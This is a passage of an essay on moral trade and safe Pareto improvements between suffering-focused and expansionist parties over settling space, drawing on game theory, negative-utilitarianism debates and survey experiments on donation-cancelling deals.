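Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer later generalised the idea. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A *safe* Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties interact that guarantees this however the original dispute would have turned out, so they don't have to agree about the default. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two parties about to go to war over territory. The two sides could instead tell their representatives to accept a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

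Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how to do this when the parties can't calculate those chances. They use a version of Chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or swerve and both suffer badly if both dare. The players agree to make their choices with tokens, such as words on slips of paper, and commit beforehand to what each combination of tokens will mean.

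| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

With tokens, every payoff moves halfway towards 5. In the original game, a player who dares gains 2 compared with swerving if the other swerves, and loses 10 if the other dares. With tokens, the player gains 1 or loses 5. The ratio is the same, so neither player has any new reason to be bolder or more cautious. If each is certain that the other will swerve, both will still dare, but each will end up with −2 instead of −9.

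The extra value comes from player 2 conceding, which he would never do without the agreement. Conceding gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Under the agreement, player 1 then gives 3 to player 2, leaving them with 5 and 3. The method would fail in ordinary Chicken, which lacks this move. There, no arrangement can improve on the 5–1 or 1–5 outcome for one player without hurting the other, so both outcomes must stay as they are. A rescaling that leaves two of a player's payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, including the −9.

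The method also assumes that people will play two games with the same structure in the same way. This is plausible for people who calculate carefully, but someone who dares out of anger may not feel the same when the game is played with slips of paper. In the case of threats, both players dare when the threatener will not back down and the victim will not give in. A surrogate goal is meant to make that outcome less terrible without changing either side's reasons for acting.

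DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether each side would want such an arrangement, since being willing to renegotiate might look weak. They imagine players who submit programs that can read one another. Each program has a default plan, and if the defaults would lead to a bad outcome for both players, the programs switch to a better outcome, provided they agree on which one. For example, two people want to meet. One values the first time slot at 3 and the second at 1, the other has the opposite preferences, and both value a third slot at 1. If each insists on their favourite slot, they don't meet and both get 0. Programs that renegotiate would choose the third slot.

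They prove that each player does at least as well by being willing to renegotiate, as long as players are certain nobody will punish them for it. Under similar assumptions, each player can secure at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one side without harming the other. In the meeting example, this minimum is 1 for each player. The result doesn't guarantee them anything more.

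In the earlier bargain over safeguards, the negative utilitarian's least favorite efficient outcome is full settlement without safeguards, which gives the expansionists everything they want. If the result applied to that bargain, she would be protected against threats and wars that caused more suffering than such a settlement would, but she would still have to bargain for safeguards. The protection would be worth much less against settlers who had made themselves love cruelty, because a cruel settlement would then be efficient too.

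## Would either side keep such an agreement?

A bargain over galaxies would have to last for billions of years, and both sides might soon lose the power to punish each other for breaking it. Settlers who agreed to basic safeguards would have to keep giving up 2 per cent of their output long after the negotiators had died. A suffering-focused party would have to leave the settlers alone even if it later found a way to stop them, and expansionists have long had reason to doubt that it would.

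### The benevolent world-exploder

In *Negative Utilitarianism*, Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that would destroy the human race painlessly. Negative utilitarianism would require the ruler to use it even if most lives were good, because people alive today are certain to suffer at least a little before they die naturally, and preventing a single future toothache would be reason enough.

Besides reducing suffering, Popper listed two other principles, which were to tolerate the tolerant and to resist tyranny. A ruler who killed everyone would seem to violate both. Smart replies that we should resist even benevolent tyrants because tyranny causes misery in the long run, but that reason does not apply if the weapon leaves no one alive to be miserable. Many ordinary reasons for keeping a promise have the same weakness, because they depend on the consequences that usually follow from breaking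 one, and someone who ended all life would face none.

Ord also gives more realistic cases. If only suffering counts, a person's death is about as good as her living on in constant bliss, and her family's grief would rarely outweigh that benefit. The best health-care system would typically be the one that saved the fewest lives.

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that total utilitarians have a parallel problem. In 1984 the philosopher Dale Jamieson described a "replacement argument", which holds that a utilitarian cannot object to painlessly killing everyone if equally happy people take their place. If the new people would be happier, the utilitarian should favour the replacement. The numbers below are invented.

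| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Total utilitarian's score | Negative utilitarian's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The present population continues | 100 | 10 | 90 | −10 |
| Everyone dies painlessly and nobody follows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone dies painlessly and happier successors follow | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | −50 |

Each theory ranks highest a future in which everyone dies, and each opposes the future the other ranks highest. Total utilitarianism, if true, would require replacing even the inhabitants of a paradise without suffering with slightly happier successors.

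Knutsson finds the total utilitarian's version more objectionable. People accept killing to prevent harm more readily than killing to make room for extra happiness. His examples are a police officer shooting an attacker and a vet putting down an injured animal. Using Smart's weapon would be very different, though, because most of its victims would want to live and would be threatening nobody.

His argument compares the two theories. If it succeeds, a total utilitarian can't claim that hers is safer, but anyone else choosing a treaty partner has reason to be wary of both. For example, a total utilitarian who had promised to keep Earth as a preserve for humans would be tempted to break her promise if the planet's matter could support more happiness in another form.

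Some philosophers change the theory instead. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, bases negative utilitarianism on unmet needs rather than on pain and pleasure, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

### Reasons against sabotage

People with suffering-focused views have given several kinds of reasons for leaving settlers alone, and some would hold up better than others if circumstances changed.

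Some of a negative utilitarian's reasons for restraint are predictions about what would follow extinction. Knutsson points out that if only humans died out, there would be more room for wild animals, many of which suffer, and nobody left to help them. If all life on Earth ended, creatures that suffer could evolve again, or aliens might settle the space that humans would have taken. An artificial intelligence that wiped out humanity might create vast numbers of sentient beings. A negative utilitarian who stopped believing these predictions would lose those reasons.

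Other reasons are strategic. Tomasik appeals to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any single round by cheating, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of this game, the successful strategies cooperated first and answered cheating with cheating. Tomasik concludes that people who want to reduce suffering should be the first to offer compromise, and should temporarily withdraw help from anyone who doesn't reciprocate. He thinks this makes sense even for someone who doesn't care what the other side wants.

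Strategy alone can give a strict negative utilitarian a reason to keep the earlier bargain. Suppose basic safeguards have cut suffering to a tenth of what careless settlement would cause. She has a chance to stop all settlement, but if she tries and fails, the settlers will abandon the safeguards. Trying would lower expected suffering only if she had more than a 90 per cent chance of success. Under strict safeguards, which leave a hundredth of the suffering, she would need more than 99 per cent. Without an agreement, she would have no safeguards to lose. Expansionists who worry about sabotage can therefore protect themselves by keeping their side of the bargain.

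Gloor's reason is broader. He imagines two altruists who both think creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering. One is optimistic about the future, while the other has become pessimistic after reading some new arguments. They fail to settle their disagreement. If the pessimist sabotaged the optimist's work, the optimist could do the same to her, and Gloor thinks no good could come of it. He regards this as a general danger of acting on naive calculations of consequences. He also thinks both could promote their values better in ways that others welcome, so his case is partly strategic.

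Magnus Vinding, in his reply to Ord for the Center for Reducing Suffering, points out that giving suffering priority over happiness doesn't commit anyone to utilitarianism. Philosophers such as Clark Wolf and Jamie Mayerfeld have combined that priority with other values that would forbid trying to destroy the world. Someone who held such values would refuse to use Smart's weapon even if nobody could stop or punish her. She would not be a strict negative utilitarian, however, because she accepts that some ways of minimising suffering are wrong.

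A strict negative utilitarian might try to get the same result by training herself to be honest and peaceful, because people with those habits usually do more good. Knutsson doesn't think this answers Smart, because killing everyone could still be the right act under strict negative utilitarianism, and it might be best for someone in an unusual position, such as a president or dictator, to be prepared to do it. Expansionists can therefore rely on people with views like Wolf's or Mayerfeld's in situations where a strict negative utilitarian's restraint would depend on the odds.

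### When settlers no longer need the agreement

Settlers would need much better odds before breaking the agreement was worthwhile. Dropping basic safeguards would regain them only 2 per cent of their output. Suppose most of their territory is still unsettled, and the suffering-focused party would have a chance p of blocking the rest if they broke the agreement. Keeping the safeguards gives them 98 per cent of the remaining output for certain, while dropping them gives an expected share of 1 − p, so they do better to keep them if p is above 2 per cent. Once they have settled everything, p is zero and they gain by dropping the safeguards.

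The parties could divide expansion into stages and require settlers to keep the safeguards in one region before moving on to the next. Tomasik compares a race to build the first artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most things a human mind can) to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, but he notes that even this race has many intermediate steps at which each side can cooperate or cheat. Stages help only while the suffering-focused party can still block the next one, and they give settlers no reason to keep the safeguards after the last.

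Expansionists can also take back their concession more easily than a suffering-focused party can. If they leave a galaxy empty, they can still settle it a million years later and lose very little by the delay. A suffering-focused party that allows settlement cannot reverse its decision, because the galaxy will have inhabitants and probably defences. Emptying it by force would mean killing or deporting everyone there, which most people with suffering-focused views would refuse to do and which could cause enormous suffering. Anyone unsure whether settlement would be good therefore has a reason to wait.

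This also makes an empty reserve fragile. If the chance of somebody breaking the promise were one in a million each year, a reserve would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten million. A rule about safeguards could fail at the same rate, but settlers could restore a safeguard they had dropped, whereas they would be unlikely to leave a galaxy they had settled.

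A promise can outlast the pressure that produced it if people come to believe in it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill recount that the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a divine revelation after intense pressure from the American government. Most Mormons today disapprove of polygamy. Likewise, if settlers adopted safeguards only as part of a deal, their descendants might be horrified at the idea of dropping them. But Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that people who conform for the sake of trade and peace may seem to agree more than they do, and that this apparent agreement may not last once they no longer need each other.

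### Outsiders

Even if both sides kept their word, someone who had never signed the agreement could take a reserve. That might be aliens, a breakaway group or settlers like the Locusts in Shulman's story of two competing civilisations. Because probes copy themselves, a single probe that landed successfully could produce enough copies to fill a galaxy. Expansionists might also let a supposedly independent group take a reserve that they had promised to leave alone.

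Guarding a galaxy requires somebody to live or work near it, so a well-protected reserve is not quite empty. If outsiders would cause 10 units of suffering in a galaxy and careful settlers would cause 1, a negative utilitarian should prefer the settlers whenever the outsiders have more than a 10 per cent chance of taking the galaxy if it is left unguarded.

The risk that outsiders will take a reserve also gives expansionists a fair reason to ask for changes, since they could argue that it is about to be lost anyway and that they should settle it first. The suffering-focused party would find it hard to check whether the danger was real or invented. An agreement could set terms in advance for careful settlers to take a threatened region, so that neither side had to negotiate after a warning came.

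### Enforcement at a distance

Tomasik imagines a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light-years across. The most distant members would send digital copies of their representatives to the centre, which would take 55 million years, and the decisions would take as long to travel back. If the supercluster held together for a trillion years, its members would have time for about 10,000 rounds of talks. He admits that this ignores the expansion of space, which would probably reduce the number.

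Sending the messages might be possible. By one estimate he cites, a 22-terawatt signal, roughly twice as much power as humanity used in the 1970s, would reach about 720 light-years. Multiplying the range by ten takes a hundred times the power, so stars and specially built probes would have to relay the signals.

Such a congress would be poor at catching cheats. If settlers on the edge dropped their safeguards, the centre would learn of it 55 million years later and its first response would take another 55 million to arrive, so the settlers could do whatever they liked for 110 million years. The wait is far shorter within a single galaxy, and the Milky Way alone has about a thousandth as many stars as the supercluster. Tomasik concludes that compromise on a cosmic scale would be worthwhile even if galaxies never bargained with each other.

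Inspectors could travel with the returning representatives, but Tomasik asks what would keep the locals from destroying the inspectors. Local leaders might have to prove at the next congress that they had let the inspectors work, but he doubts that anyone could verify the proof. He prefers to place a balanced mixture of factions in every galaxy, so that each can keep the others in check without waiting for help. The suffering-focused party would then need members in every settled galaxy, with enough power to restrain the other factions. If a local war wiped them out, the rest of the supercluster might never find out.

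Honest settlers may also stop believing in the agreement, since people who learn and argue for billions of years will revise their opinions. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain why a small disagreement now could become a large one later. Two people who walk 10 metres from the same spot are still close together whichever directions they take, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction leaves them far apart.

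The harm from later lapses depends on how bad the lapsed galaxies become. Suppose the civilisations in a million galaxies adopt basic safeguards, which lower the suffering in each galaxy from 10 units to 1. If 1 per cent of them later let the safeguards lapse and suffering there returns to 10, the average rises only to 1.09. If 1 per cent become cruel and produce 1,000 units each, the average rises to about 11, which is worse than the 10 units without any agreement. A suffering-focused party can therefore tolerate a fair amount of carelessness, but it needs a way to prevent or contain the rare civilisation that becomes cruel.

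### Agreeing before the first launch

Because of these difficulties, Tomasik concludes that the reachable universe would be easiest to divide before anyone sends out self-copying probes. The factions could each take their own region, or they could agree on a compromise "payload" that every probe would carry. He notes that a shared payload would keep any faction from colonising more than its fair share. The payload could also include the minimum rule on suffering that a suffering-focused faction would want everyone to follow.

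Everyone able to launch a probe would have to join, since one early launch could undermine the agreement. The parties would also be writing rules when nobody knew which kinds of software could suffer. A list of banned processes might miss the worst ones or forbid harmless ones, so the payload would need a way to add to the list as knowledge improved. But settlers could abuse any power to revise the rules, so who holds that power matters as much as the original list.

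Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could let the parties make binding contracts. For instance, both sides might inspect an AI system before launch and put a copy in charge of the safeguards in each settlement. The copy would already be there if somebody cheated, which would remove the delay of 110 million years.

Such a contract requires these systems to keep the same goals while everything around them changes. Tomasik doubts that machines that keep learning can do this, and he thinks that galaxies out of contact would probably develop different goals and might eventually fight. The disagreement is about engineering, and nobody has been able to test either opinion over more than a few years. If the goals do change, a contract signed before launch could still protect the nearest and earliest settlements, where the parties can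 compare copies and replace faulty ones.

### How people respond to moral trade

Even an enforceable agreement needs people willing to sign it. In 2012, an American law professor planned a website, RePledge, where supporters of opposing presidential candidates could cancel out each other's donations by sending the money to charity instead. The Federal Election Commission allowed it, but the project ran out of money before it launched.

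Pelc, in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, an early draft, tested a similar idea on 4,383 Americans in two survey experiments during the 2024 election year. In the first, 2,244 people imagined having $100 for a political cause and meeting Taylor, who planned to give $100 to the opposite side. Both could instead give their money to a charity the respondent had chosen, such as a children's hospital. Pelc randomly assigned people to a version about the two main parties or one about abortion. Beforehand, half read about logrolling, in which members of Congress trade votes, and the rest read about how a bill becomes law.

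About 86 per cent accepted the deal about parties and 73 per cent the one about abortion. People with stronger opinions were less willing, though most of them still agreed. Pelc asked everyone for their main reason to hesitate:

| Main concern | Deal about parties | Deal about abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 305 | 256 |
| People shouldn't make deals over moral or political beliefs | 160 | 189 |
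| My side uses donations more effectively | 136 | 155 |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 44 | 140 |
| None of these | 477 | 382 |

Distrust was the most common specific worry in both versions. On abortion, however, the two moral objections together outnumbered it, by 329 to 256.

Pelc meant the second experiment to be a harder test. It ran from 1 to 4 November, just before the election, with 2,139 Democrats and Republicans, and replaced the charity with the conservation of public parks. The imaginary partner, Alex, was either a moderate or a strongly committed supporter of the other party. About 83 per cent of participants still agreed, including 78 per cent of strong partisans and 88 per cent of moderates. How committed Alex was to the other party made almost no difference.

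Pelc had expected a more committed opponent to make the deal more attractive, because stopping that person's donation would seem a bigger win. His formula doesn't support this prediction. If a Democrat gives D dollars to her party and a Republican gives R to his, her payoff is

γ × (D − R) + α × (200 − D − R),

where γ is how strongly she cares about the party contest and α is how much she values a dollar for the parks. The Republican's commitment doesn't appear in it. With γ = 2 and α = 0.5, the possible results for her are:

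| | Republican keeps the deal | Republican breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat keeps the deal | 100 | −150 |
| Democrat breaks it | 250 | 0 |

She gains 150 by breaking the deal whatever he does, so without enforcement this is a prisoner's dilemma. The more either side cares about the contest, the more it gains by cheating, so a committed opponent is a riskier partner.

The surveys show that many people like the idea of moral trade. They provide little evidence about whether people would keep a bargain, because no money changed hands and respondents had no chance to cheat. The stakes were also a hypothetical $100, and most people would feel they were giving up far more if they permanently abandoned a moral cause.

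Pelc also tested whether a successful trade would make people more tolerant. Some respondents answered questions about the other party after learning that Alex had agreed to the deal, and others answered beforehand. Those who answered afterwards were slightly more tolerant, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the abstract of another version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, Pelc is more hopeful, writing that moral trade may itself reduce polarisation.

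### Sacred values

The passage about logrolling made people less willing to trade, although Pelc had expected it to make the deal seem normal. This may be because it reminded them of taboo trade-offs, in which people exchange something they consider sacred for something they consider ordinary. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found in 2000 that people who face such a trade-off may reaffirm the threatened value more strongly, a response they called moral cleansing. In Pelc's first study, the passage made respondents who leaned towards fixed moral rules less willing to trade, but had no measurable effect on those who judged actions mainly by their results. The second group was small, so the comparison is imprecise.

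Sacred values can be recent, as in Tomasik's example of Iran's nuclear programme. Preventing torture is already sacred to many people, and settling the stars could become sacred to some. If the leaders of these groups signed an agreement that exchanged one for the other, their supporters might reject it once a critic called it vote-trading.

### Cooperating without a contract

Some people argue that the two sides could cooperate without a contract, an inspector or even any contact. Under this idea, called superrationality, two people who reason in the same way and face the same choice can each expect the other to choose as they do. They will probably both cooperate or both cheat, and since cooperating is better for both, each should cooperate. Caspar Oesterheld extended this to agents scattered across a vast universe, and Knutsson uses a similar argument against killing everyone, since doing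 so would be evidence that similar agents elsewhere also do things one would abhor. The main doubt is whether real parties are alike enough. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a tentative discussion of Oesterheld's idea, lists many differences between possible cooperators, including how common their values are, what they know and how easily others can help them. It suggests that they could still follow the same general method for choosing how to cooperate, even if the method leads each of them to act differently. It warns, though, that people may persuade themselves that a rule is fair to everyone when they chose it because it favours them. Settlers who already hold every galaxy they want may also see no reason to expect a small movement that depends on their goodwill to choose as they do.
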